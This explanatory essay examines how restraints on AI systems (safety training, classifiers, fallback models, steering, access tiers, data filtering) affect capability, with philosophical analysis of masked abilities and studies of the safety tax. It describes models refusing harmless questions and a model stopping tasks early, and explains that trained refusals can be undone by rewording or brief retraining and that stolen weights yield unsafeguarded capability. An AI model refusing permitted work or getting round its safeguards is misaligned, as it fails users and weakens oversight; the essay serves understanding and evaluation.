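# Restrained and unrestrained AI systems: what limits do to capability, and where the limits sit

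## What a restraint on an AI system is, and where it can be placed

A restraint on an AI system is anything a developer or operator adds to make the system do less than it otherwise would. Chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models, which are networks trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. Most of these assistants have several restraints, such as training that teaches the model to refuse, detectors that screen requests, limits on tools and spending, and rules about who may use which version. A restraint may make a system less capable, or it may only make the system refuse more requests or be less available, depending on the type of restraint and where it acts.

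In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a single model under two names: Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, and Claude Fable 5, which is open to everyone. Suppose a security engineer asks both versions for working attack code against a known flaw in a web server. Mythos answers. With Fable, a detector flags the request as offensive security work, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, the two versions have "the same underlying model weights". Fable is therefore less capable in what it gives the engineer, but the network that could have written the better answer is unchanged. Explaining this difference requires some knowledge of how such a system is built.

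### How a deployed system is built

A language model begins as a network of numbers with random values. These numbers are the weights, and they determine how the network responds to any input. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next. Formally, training lowers the quantity

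L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the t-th token, a word or piece of a word. Most of what a model can do with chemistry or computer code has its origin here. For Fable and Mythos, Anthropic lists public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, with filters that remove duplicates and sort the material. The network that comes out of pretraining continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions.

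Post-training turns this network into an assistant. The developer trains it further on example conversations, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, people or another program score them, and the weights are adjusted to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and keep to set behaviour. It changes the same weights as all the earlier training, so the refusals are not stored in a separate file. Developers often also keep a helpful-only variant, which assists without refusing, to test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic used one for most of its biological weapons testing of Mythos 5, and also gives outside evaluators versions with and without harmlessness training.

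The next stage is deployment, which covers everything around the model when someone uses it. The operator (often the developer, but for a downloadable model anyone with the hardware) adds standing instructions to the start of each conversation, connects tools, sets budgets, screens traffic and decides who gets an account. The weights do not change while the model answers, but users interact with the whole system and cannot easily tell which part of it produced a disappointing result.

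### Capability, propensity and delivered performance

Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it to the task and gives it a fair chance. Propensity is what it tends to do, whether or not it is asked. The two can differ even when nobody has added a restraint. In an Anthropic test where models had to speed up a language-model training task, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a speedup of about 51 times and its successor, Opus 4.8, only about 33 times. In the transcripts, the newer model typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to the older model's best. Anthropic concluded that the capability was there but "not as consistently exercised". Anyone who read only the headline scores would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less skilled, when it was less persistent.

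Delivered performance is a third quantity: the results that a given user gets from the system as deployed, with refusals and substitutions counted. A simple formula holds the pieces together. Let f be the share of a user's requests that the safeguards block, a the success rate on the requests that get through, and b the success rate on the blocked ones after whatever happens next. Then

D = (1 − f)·a + f·b

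With a plain refusal, b is zero, and with a substitute model, it is that model's success rate on the blocked requests. In a hypothetical example, a system blocks 10% of someone's requests and succeeds on 80% of the rest. Delivered performance is 72% if the system refuses the blocked requests and 77% if it hands them to a model that succeeds on half of them. The main model's capability is the same in both cases.

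For the security engineer, f is close to one. Anthropic found that Fable's detectors fired consistently across all its cybersecurity tests, which left Fable performing almost exactly like Opus 4.8. It therefore published security results only for Mythos, with safeguards off. That was sensible for a risk assessment, because restraints can fail and the assessor needs to know what the system can do without them, but a customer deciding what to buy needs D. Propensity also has to be interpreted carefully when a system contains more than one model. Anthropic describes Fable's overall propensity as generally "a mixture of the behavior of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8".

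### Where a restraint can act

Published lists of safeguards mostly sort them by stage or by department. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) divides them into model training, product deployment and monitoring after deployment. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) separates technical measures from operational ones, so training methods and content filters are grouped as technical and access rules as operational. A more useful test for the question of capability is which restraints remain when the weights are copied to another computer.

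Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so a thief who took Fable's would also have Mythos.

| Restraint | What it changes | Who can change it back | Does it travel with a copy of the weights? |
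|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | What the network learns in the first place | Anyone who holds the weights, has the missing material and can train on it | Yes |
| Safety training | The weights, so that the model refuses some requests | The developer, or anyone able to train a copy further | Yes |
| Unlearning | The weights, so as to suppress a chosen body of knowledge or skill | The same people, with an effort that depends on the method | Yes |
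| Steering | The model's internal activity while it runs | The operator, by switching it off | No, unless someone writes the change into the weights |
| Small add-on weights | A few extra numbers that the operator loads beside the main weights | The operator, by unloading them | Only if the add-on goes too, or someone has merged it in |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message | Whoever writes the prompt | No |
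| Classifiers | Whether a request or an answer gets through | The operator | No |
| Fallback | Which model answers a blocked request | The operator, and in some products the customer | No |
| Access tiers | Which users get which version | The operator | No |
| Tools, sandbox, time and token budgets | What the model can reach and how long it can work | Whoever runs the software around the model | No |
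| Stop or pause | Whether the system runs at all | The operator | No; a copy elsewhere runs on |

Filtering is the earliest restraint. The developer removes material such as documents on dangerous virology from the pretraining text so that the model never develops the hazardous ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens this to inherently safe design in engineering, but lists many reasons it is hard: cost, filter errors, damage to dataset quality, the many languages of the internet, and the dependence of harm on context. For example, the same chapter on viral genetics could be used by a medical student or an attacker.

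Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. In the experiments of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), it helped to build durable safeguards against knowledge used as a proxy for biological weapons expertise. It worked much less well for toxic language. A model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text was hardly better protected against further training, and it seemed easier to steer into bad behaviour with a few examples in the prompt. The proposed explanation is that some bad behaviour requires no precise information, so a filter has little to withhold. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the example of what to filter in the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers is data that could give a model bad propensities, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how it reached an answer. The toxicity result is a reason to doubt that filtering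 alone would give lasting protection against such propensities.

Safety training and unlearning both change the weights of a finished network. Safety training works on propensity: the model still has harmful knowledge but refuses to share it. Unlearning is supposed to work on capability by removing the knowledge itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as training with specialised algorithms "meant to actively suppress harmful capabilities", but a suppressed ability may still be there. The distinction matters a great deal to someone with a downloaded copy and the means to train it, but hardly at all to someone who uses the model over the internet and cannot change its weights to remove a trained refusal.

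The system prompt is the easiest restraint to change, because it is only text. Before release, Anthropic found that its new model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer site, and left the training fix for future models. A system prompt fix works only where that prompt is used.

Classifiers are separate detectors that can read the request, the answer, or the model's internal activity while it works. Anthropic describes Fable's screening for cyber misuse as having two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, checks all traffic. A second language model then checks whatever the probe flags, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with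 Fable 5*, the checks also cover files, stored memory and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

An operator can adjust these restraints after release. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on 6 August 2026, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) puts the reduction in biology blocks at about 85%. For many biologists, f fell sharply, so the performance delivered to them could rise overnight even though the underlying model had not become more capable.

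How much a block affects the user depends on the fallback, the rule for what happens next. Anthropic's own apps automatically send the request to an Opus model and show a notice. Users can turn this switching off, in which case the conversation pauses. Developers who call Fable through the programming interface get a refusal and no substitute by default. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, they can retry with another model or have the interface do it for them. The same classifier result can therefore leave b at zero or at the level of a fairly strong model, depending on a setting.

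Access tiers determine which restraints apply to which users, and an operator can lift restraints one subject at a time. At launch, Anthropic gave its cybersecurity partners Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. The versions in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still follow this arrangement, with one underlying model and Mythos available through two verification programmes. The EU code also counts initially withholding a model's weights from public download as a form of staged access. Unlike access through an account, a public release of weights cannot be revoked, because the company cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

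Limits on tools, time and budget work differently from all of these, because no one has to judge any request. A language model on its own only produces text. A harness, the software that runs the model on a task, turns some of that text into actions, such as running a program or opening a web page, and feeds the results back to the model. Without a browser, the model cannot look anything up. In a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, its commands should reach nothing outside. Anthropic's interface also has task budgets and an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Customers impose limits too. Anthropic judged that governments would probably make more restricted use of its models than it does itself, and counted this as a moderate reduction in risk. These limits make capability hard to define, because a fair chance to show it presumably includes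 suitable tools and enough time. A model that fails a task in ten minutes without a code interpreter may be incapable of it, or may have needed more time or the interpreter.

The bluntest restraint is to stop the system. For an agent, a model that works through many steps without a person in between, this means ending the process or withholding its next turn. For a product, it means closing access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how the company closed access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it. Neither step requires changing the model's weights, and a stop works only on machines the operator controls.

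### Why "the model or the deployment" is a matter of degree

Unlike most rows of the table, steering and add-on weights do not fall clearly on one side, and a short-lived decision by Anthropic shows why this matters. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted a passage from the first version of the Fable 5 system card about requests for help building frontier language models. Fable would answer these requests itself rather than hand them to another model, but Anthropic would make it less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)", without the user knowing. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and many researchers were angrier than he was. Two days after the release, Anthropic's revised card replaced the hidden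 limits with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

Steering works as follows. While a model processes text, each layer of the network passes on a list of numbers for every token, the activation vector h. To steer, the operator first needs a direction v that goes with some trait. A common way to find one is to average h over prompts that show the trait and subtract the average over prompts that do not. During use, the software then adds a multiple of that direction at a chosen layer:

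h′ = h + α·v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. The stored weights do not change.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the best-known version, the operator replaces a large weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An operator can load the extra weights for one request and remove them for the next.

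Both methods are located in the model, since they alter the computation that produces the answer, but they belong to the deployment in terms of control, since the operator applies them at run time and can remove them. Even the location depends partly on where the change is stored. Adding α·v to a layer's output at every token has exactly the same effect as adding it to that layer's bias, a constant stored with the weights. A copy of the model includes the change if it is saved in the model file, but not if the serving software applies it.

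It is therefore better to ask two questions about any restraint than to assign it to one side: does it change the computation, and who can turn it off? A probe reads internal activity without changing the computation. Safety training changes the computation, and anyone who can train the weights further can undo it. Steering may make the running network produce a worse answer, though the same stored network would do better with α set to zero. Blocking is at least visible. A tester who encountered hidden steering would record a low score and have no reason to doubt it, which is a good argument against hiding it, apart from the annoyance to users.

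### Braking a system and braking development

"Brake" can also mean slowing AI development as a whole. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argues for slowing down but calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". The most concrete step is that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). HuffPost Greece reported the news under a headline saying the company "puts a brake" on artificial intelligence. Such a delay doesn't change what models already in use, such as Fable, can do. Some restraints on finished systems, however, are also meant to slow development. *Anthropic CEO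 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Similarly, Fable's classifiers against frontier model development block individual requests because Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards.

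## When a blocked ability still counts as an ability

Whether Claude Fable 5 can write working attack code depends on what "can" means. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which writes such code, but a customer who asks Fable for it gets an answer from a weaker model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains the distinction between general and specific abilities with the example of a trained tennis player. On a court with a racket and a ball, she has the specific ability to serve. Miles away without a racket, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the general one, because she has not lost her training. Similarly, while the detectors are on, Fable's network keeps the general ability to write the code and lacks only the specific ability.

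A test score does not show which kind of ability is missing. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that benchmark results are inferences, not direct measurements, because treating a score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what capability means. If a model refuses half the questions in an exam and gets the rest right, it scores 50%. An examiner could conclude that it knows half the subject or all of it, depending on how they count refusals.

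### Success when the model tries

Two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". Their fuller definition runs roughly as follows:

An AI system M can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, M reliably succeeds at X across suitable questions when the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at X.

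Here M is only the network's weights and architecture. The system prompt, the content filters and the method of choosing each next word are part of B. Since the definition requires only that some B work, an evaluator may look for the conditions that suit the model best.

The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It would eventually produce a correct proof, but nobody would credit it with the ability to prove theorems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the idea more exact by using p, the probability that a model solves a given task within a fixed computing budget. A task is out of reach if p is effectively zero and within the model's capability if p is above a chosen threshold. Between those levels, results are unstable. The right threshold depends on the stakes. Harding and Sharadin note that even one situation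 in which a model produces hate speech may be a concern.

Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" is to change the input and see whether the output changes when it should. Trying in this sense does not require the model to want anything. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question should not. If the prompt also told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would stay at 57 after the change, so the model would have answered the first sum correctly without trying to add. A model can also try and fail, for instance by answering 58 to the first sum and 59 to the second.

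To measure the capability, the evaluator throws away the outputs that are not attempts and scores the rest. Provided that only attempts can succeed,

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try)

Suppose a model attempts 2% of the questions on some forbidden subject and gets 90% of those attempts right. Its raw success rate is 1.8%, but the figure that matters for capability is 90%. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human feedback mostly makes a model less likely to try and leaves its success rate on attempts unchanged. Such training makes few updates to the weights compared with earlier training, and its usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model. A little further training undoes it, and the right prompts get around it. Harding and Sharadin also warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts, since the 2% that the model attempts may be the easy questions.

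### Masks and finks

A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass has even while it sits untouched on a shelf. Under the simplest definition, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to happen. So a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the standard counterexamples.

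One counterexample to the simple definition, from the philosophers Johnston and Bird, is a glass in protective packing. The glass would not break if struck, but it seems as fragile as ever. Johnston calls the packing a mask and Bird calls it an antidote. Another counterexample, from Martin, is a live electrical wire attached to a device, called a fink, that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes the wire dead. A mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect, while a fink of this kind removes the disposition just before it would show. Bird (2004) concludes from such cases that the simple definition is false.

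A classifier masks an ability without removing it. Harding and Sharadin discuss a perfect content filter in these terms, with the model keeping its generic ability and lacking only the ability to use it in that deployment. Some philosophers, such as Choi and Gundersen, would object to this description. They hold that a glass in protective packing is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. One could likewise say that Fable can write attack code only with its classifiers off. Both sides agree on what happens once someone removes the packing, so the disagreement makes little practical difference. Still, David Lewis's view gives some reason to prefer the language of masks. He held that an object's dispositions depend only on its inner make-up (though his own treatment of masks fits this awkwardly). If he was right, two identical glasses are equally fragile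 wherever they are, and Fable's network can do whatever Mythos's can.

The hidden restraint described in Fable's first system card is the closest match to a fink. It could work through steering or add-on weights, in which case the running network would lose some of its skill just as someone tried to use it, although the stored weights stayed the same.

Trained refusals are harder to classify because the interference is in the model's weights. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, deny that a person's own contrary dispositions can mask a disposition to follow a rule, since some of those contrary dispositions are "both relatively permanent and intrinsic to the agent". If the same holds for networks, a model with a trained refusal lacks the ability to answer, rather than having a masked ability. Other philosophers accept inner masks and finks, and the dispute is unresolved.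 For language models, much depends on whether the refusal is permanent. If a reworded prompt or brief training removes it, the refusal seems to be a mask.

A model that always refused would also be a problem for the conditional analysis. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to, so he cannot take one in any ordinary sense. Harding and Sharadin admit that a model which never attempted hate speech under any prompt would be a similar case. It would be natural to say that training had removed the ability, even if the model would still succeed if it tried. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that accounts of ability as a disposition to act when trying share some of these problems.

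Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which is to ask whether the model could reach the same result by trying something else that it is fairly likely to do. A model that never explains how to make a compound may still correct the mistakes in a student's explanation. If so, it still has the ability.

Filtering training data is meant to keep a model from learning an ability rather than to block one it already has, so it is neither a mask nor a fink. If the filter removed everything relevant and the model cannot work out the missing material from what is left, the model fails even when it tries. Real filters make errors, however, so a filtered model may still learn fragments of the subject.

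### The case for judging the whole system

On the rival view, only what the whole system delivers matters. The philosopher Randolph Clarke makes a similar point about people: if something outside a person's control would stop them from acting, they are in an ordinary sense unable to act, whatever capacity they have. A user is in that position when a classifier blocks their requests. Harding and Sharadin themselves distinguish what a model can do from what its users can do with it, and they leave the latter for other work.

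In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions make little sense until someone specifies where and how a model is used. In a phishing attack, for example, the email itself is ordinary, and the model never sees the malicious web page or attachment. Their argument is about safety, mainly misuse, rather than capability itself. *ai safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

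Comparing two models that refuse every chemistry question is a good test of both views. Suppose the first learned chemistry in pretraining and then learned to refuse, while the developer of the second filtered chemistry out of its training data and also taught it to refuse. A student gets no answers from either, so the delivered performance is zero for both, even though the first model learned the subject.

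Now suppose a thief copies both sets of weights and removes the refusals. The first model answers chemistry questions well, and the second invents answers. If capability were only what a system delivers, removing the refusals would have made the first model capable in chemistry without teaching it any. This is hard to accept, and a risk assessor who had treated the two models as equal would have missed the danger from the first.

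The assessor also has to consider more than what the network can do, because its abilities do not show how likely anyone is to remove the refusals or how much harm the answers would add. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information on making pathogens is already online, and that the hard parts of an attack are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. They wrote this well before models such as Mythos 5, so the answers may add more now. But a model that refuses all chemistry questions could still help an attacker buy equipment, and it would refuse a pharmacist's innocent question.

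The two views differ mainly in what they hold fixed. Harding and Sharadin say that a model's boundary is largely a matter of convention, and suggest that anything that stays the same across all evaluations can count as part of the model. The refusal is fixed for the student, while almost nothing is fixed for the thief. The network's capability is therefore the right measure if someone might remove the restraint, and delivered performance is the right measure for people who must use the system as it is.

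### Three tests of suppressed against absent

*Suppressed* here means that the ability is still in the network, and *absent* means that it is not. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists two relevant open questions: how to separate a lack of ability from a failure to invoke it, and how to prove that an ability is missing without trying every possible input. Three tests help, though none is decisive. If each restraint works as intended, the results should look like this:

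| Restraint | Does better elicitation bring the ability back? | How much further training does it take? | Is related knowledge usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Yes, once the operator switches it off | None | Yes |
| Trained refusal | Yes, unless the refusal is nearly perfect | Much less than for a model that never had the ability | Yes, where the question does not trigger a refusal |
| Filtered training data | No, unless the prompt supplies the missing material | About as much as for any model that never had it | Only where the filter let it through |

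Better elicitation can show that a model still has a blocked ability. The tester leaves the weights alone and changes the wording, the worked examples in the prompt, the sampling method, and the filters. If the ability returns reliably, the model had it all along. Failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the tester may not have found the right prompt, and a model trained to hide an ability may not show it under any prompt.

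A success can also mislead, because a helpful prompt may contain the answer. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) separates what a system has stored from assistance, which is a change to the input that makes the task easier without changing what is stored. A filtered model that answers from a pasted textbook chapter has shown that it can read, but not that it already knew the chemistry. Repeated attempts can produce a success without a reliable ability. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each try therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand tries. That may still be useful to someone who can check the answers easily.

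**Further training.** The tester trains the restrained model on the missing subject and counts the examples it needs to reach a set score. A control model, as similar as possible but without any earlier training in the subject, gets the same lessons. If the restrained model needs n examples and the control needs m, the saving is

S = 1 − n/m

If the restrained model needs 50 examples and the control needs 5,000, S is 0.99, and the ability was almost certainly suppressed. If both need 5,000, S is zero, and the test provides no evidence of a suppressed ability. The same comparison can help show whether unlearning has erased a skill or only suppressed it.

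The main weakness is that the extra training may itself teach the ability. Harding and Sharadin treat success after very little training as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, but they count the retrained model as a different one. A strong general model may also learn an unfamiliar subject quickly, so a small n alone is weak evidence. A control is therefore important, but a good one is hard to build. It should match the restrained model in mathematics, physics and general reasoning, since any advantage there would also shorten the training. Building it means repeating the pretraining without the chemistry, which is affordable for a small research model but hardly for a frontier one.

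An easier safeguard is to keep the answers out of the lessons. The tester could train the model to answer questions about acids and then ask about metals. If the model now gives correct facts about metals that were not in the lessons and do not follow from them, it cannot have learned them from the lessons. If it still refuses, the result is unclear, because the training may have lifted the refusal only for acids. Intermediate savings are also hard to interpret. If S is 0.4, the model may have kept part of the ability, or only related knowledge that makes the ability easier to learn.

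To test for related knowledge, the tester looks for tasks that need it but do not look like forbidden questions. A model that refuses chemistry questions might still explain why a steel bridge rusts faster near the sea, or spot the wrong quantity in a soap recipe. Correct answers across many such tasks would suggest that it learned a good deal of chemistry, but would not show that it could plan a difficult synthesis, because a narrow filter can remove only the advanced material and leave the basics intact. Harding and Sharadin make the same point about an expert on Chinese vases, whose skill at spotting forgeries from one dynasty is evidence of skill with another only if the vases are similar enough. Wrong answers are also ambiguous, since a broad refusal may extend to harmless related subjects. Harding and Sharadin also allow evidence from inside the network, such as whether it represents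 the relevant properties of a question. This can reveal knowledge that does not appear in the answers, but a network may represent a fact without being able to use it.

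## Scores before and after safety training

A direct way to look for lost ability is to give a model the same tests before and after safety training. If the training has only made the model less willing to help with harmful requests, its scores in mathematics or translation should not change. Researchers call a loss on such tests the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as

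T = Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_after)

where Φ is the score on a fixed set of general tests and θ stands for the weights. A model that scores 70% before and 66% after pays a tax of four points. If the model improves, T is negative. Some researchers don't count improvements. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method for reasoning models, a model that gets better simply pays no tax.

A positive T does not prove that the model lost ability, because a model also scores lower if it refuses harmless questions or stops working too early.

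### The choice of baseline

A comparison of scores before and after safety training can show a gain or a loss, depending on which earlier model counts as "before". Suppose a pretrained model scores 50% on a test, instruction training raises this to 60%, and safety training then lowers it to 57%. The final score is seven points higher than the pretrained model's but three points lower than the instruction-trained model's.

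A raw network, trained only to continue text, may not give an answer it has learned. Instruction training fixes much of this, and the resulting rise in scores can hide a loss from safety training.

An instruction-trained baseline better isolates the effect of safety training, but many released models of this kind have already had some. Sun and colleagues define θ_before as the pretrained weights, but their experiments start from the released instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Their results therefore reflect the loss of capability from additional safety training.

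If no earlier version is public, researchers can edit the refusals out of a copy of the finished model and compare the copy with the original. The copy keeps the other changes from safety training. The edit can also damage the copy, which would make the capability lost to safety training look smaller than it is. A developer's helpful-only variant would be closer to what researchers need, but developers rarely release one.

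### Early results on language models

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first studies of the alignment tax. It found that modest interventions to make large models more helpful, honest and harmless did not reduce their performance.

A few months later, OpenAI found a clearer loss when it turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). OpenAI trained the model first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human labellers rank the model's answers and a second network, the reward model, learns from those rankings how to score them. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. But during RLHF, performance fell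 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation.

Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. In simplified form, the training then maximises

reward on the model's answers + γ · log p(pretraining text)

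where γ sets how much the pretraining text counts. The second term penalises any change that makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Labellers liked the resulting assistant just as much, so the lost points were not a necessary price of following instructions. They may not have been a price of safety either. As a later paper from Anthropic points out, InstructGPT had no separate training in harmlessness.

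That later paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), did include such training. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The researchers trained models of various sizes on both kinds of data, then compared their average accuracy on seven tests of language and knowledge with that of the same models after pretraining alone.

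Small models scored lower after the training, in some cases much lower. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (weights) improved when the prompt contained only the question and stayed level when it also contained worked examples. Worked examples show a raw model what kind of answer the tester wants. Because the trained models' advantage disappeared when the raw models had this help, it probably came from understanding the task better rather than from knowing more. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the only test on which the large models did not improve. The same training also made models already specialised in code better at programming. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about large ones.

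OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives before-and-after results for a much stronger model. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the raw network averaged 73.7% and the version after RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI left out the free-response parts because its method for collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. Scores on individual exams changed more than the average. SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2% and SAT writing from 90.9% to 84.1%, while a local chemistry olympiad exam rose from 51.7% to 63.3%. The chemistry gain is about seven questions on a 60-question exam, and chance could account for much of it. The nearly unchanged average is better evidence, but because the baseline is a raw network, a gain from instruction training could have offset a similar loss from safety training.

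### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models learn to write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three of these models, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and trained them further on 1,000 safety examples, with five passes through the set. They used two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, which they made themselves and which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of thinking and a flat refusal, and SafeChain, from earlier work, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. They then measured accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer.

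| Model | Safety examples | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled | SafeChain | 54.5% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| LIMO | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |
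| LIMO | DirectRefusal | 34.8% | 1.2% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered each model's score by around 15 points or more. The researchers also tested s1.1 on two sets of mathematics problems, and its average over all three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The Qwen model it was built on had scored 40.8% before any reasoning training, so five passes of training on 1,000 refusals more than cancelled the gain from reasoning training. With SafeChain, the average fell only to 56.3%, about seven points below the reasoning model but more than 15 points above the original Qwen model.

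It is not clear how much ability the models really lost. A model that sees the same short reasoning thousands of times may learn to reason briefly about everything, which would ruin its score on hard mathematics even if it could still solve the problems. Better elicitation or a little retraining would help show whether the model had lost the ability or had only stopped using it. Brevity is probably not the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other research in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy.

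After training on SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only one point, but its harmful answers fell by less than nine points. Huang and colleagues suggest the loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what the smaller one would write anyway. LIMO lost eight points and became no safer, so learning to refuse cannot explain its loss, and the training seems simply to have damaged it.

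### Scoring only the questions a model answers

Harding and Sharadin propose scoring only genuine attempts, which keeps refusals from counting as ignorance. But this creates a selection problem, because the model's own behavior determines which questions are scored.

Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Before safety training, a model answers all of them and gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, for a score of 60%. After training, it gets 80% of the easy ones right, refuses 40 of the hard ones, and gets 3 of the remaining 10 right. If the score counts only the questions it answers, it rises to 72% (43 of 60), although the model has got worse at the easy questions and no better at the hard ones.

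This problem affects the main result of Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They gave 26 models 864 questions from surveys about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the models' answers with the average human response. Their score runs from 0 to 1:

1 − |model's answer − human average| / width of the answer scale

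If people average 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, the model scores about 0.67. Zahraei and colleagues marked 29 questions as sensitive, on topics such as gender equality and domestic violence, and 47 as benign. Instruction-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. The researchers call this 11.5-point difference the safety tax, but the difference is between two kinds of question, not between a model before and after training.

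The before-and-after evidence comes mainly from OLMo 32B, an open model with public copies from several stages of training. It refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after supervised training on example answers, 18.6% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, its score on the questions it answered rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there.

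A rough calculation shows how much refusals could be distorting the comparison. If the earliest version would have scored 0.60 on the questions it refused, as it did on those it answered, the final version's average over all the sensitive questions would be lower only if it would have scored below about 0.48 on the ones it refused, compared with 0.67 on the rest. This is possible, but only if the final version was much less able to answer the questions it refused correctly.

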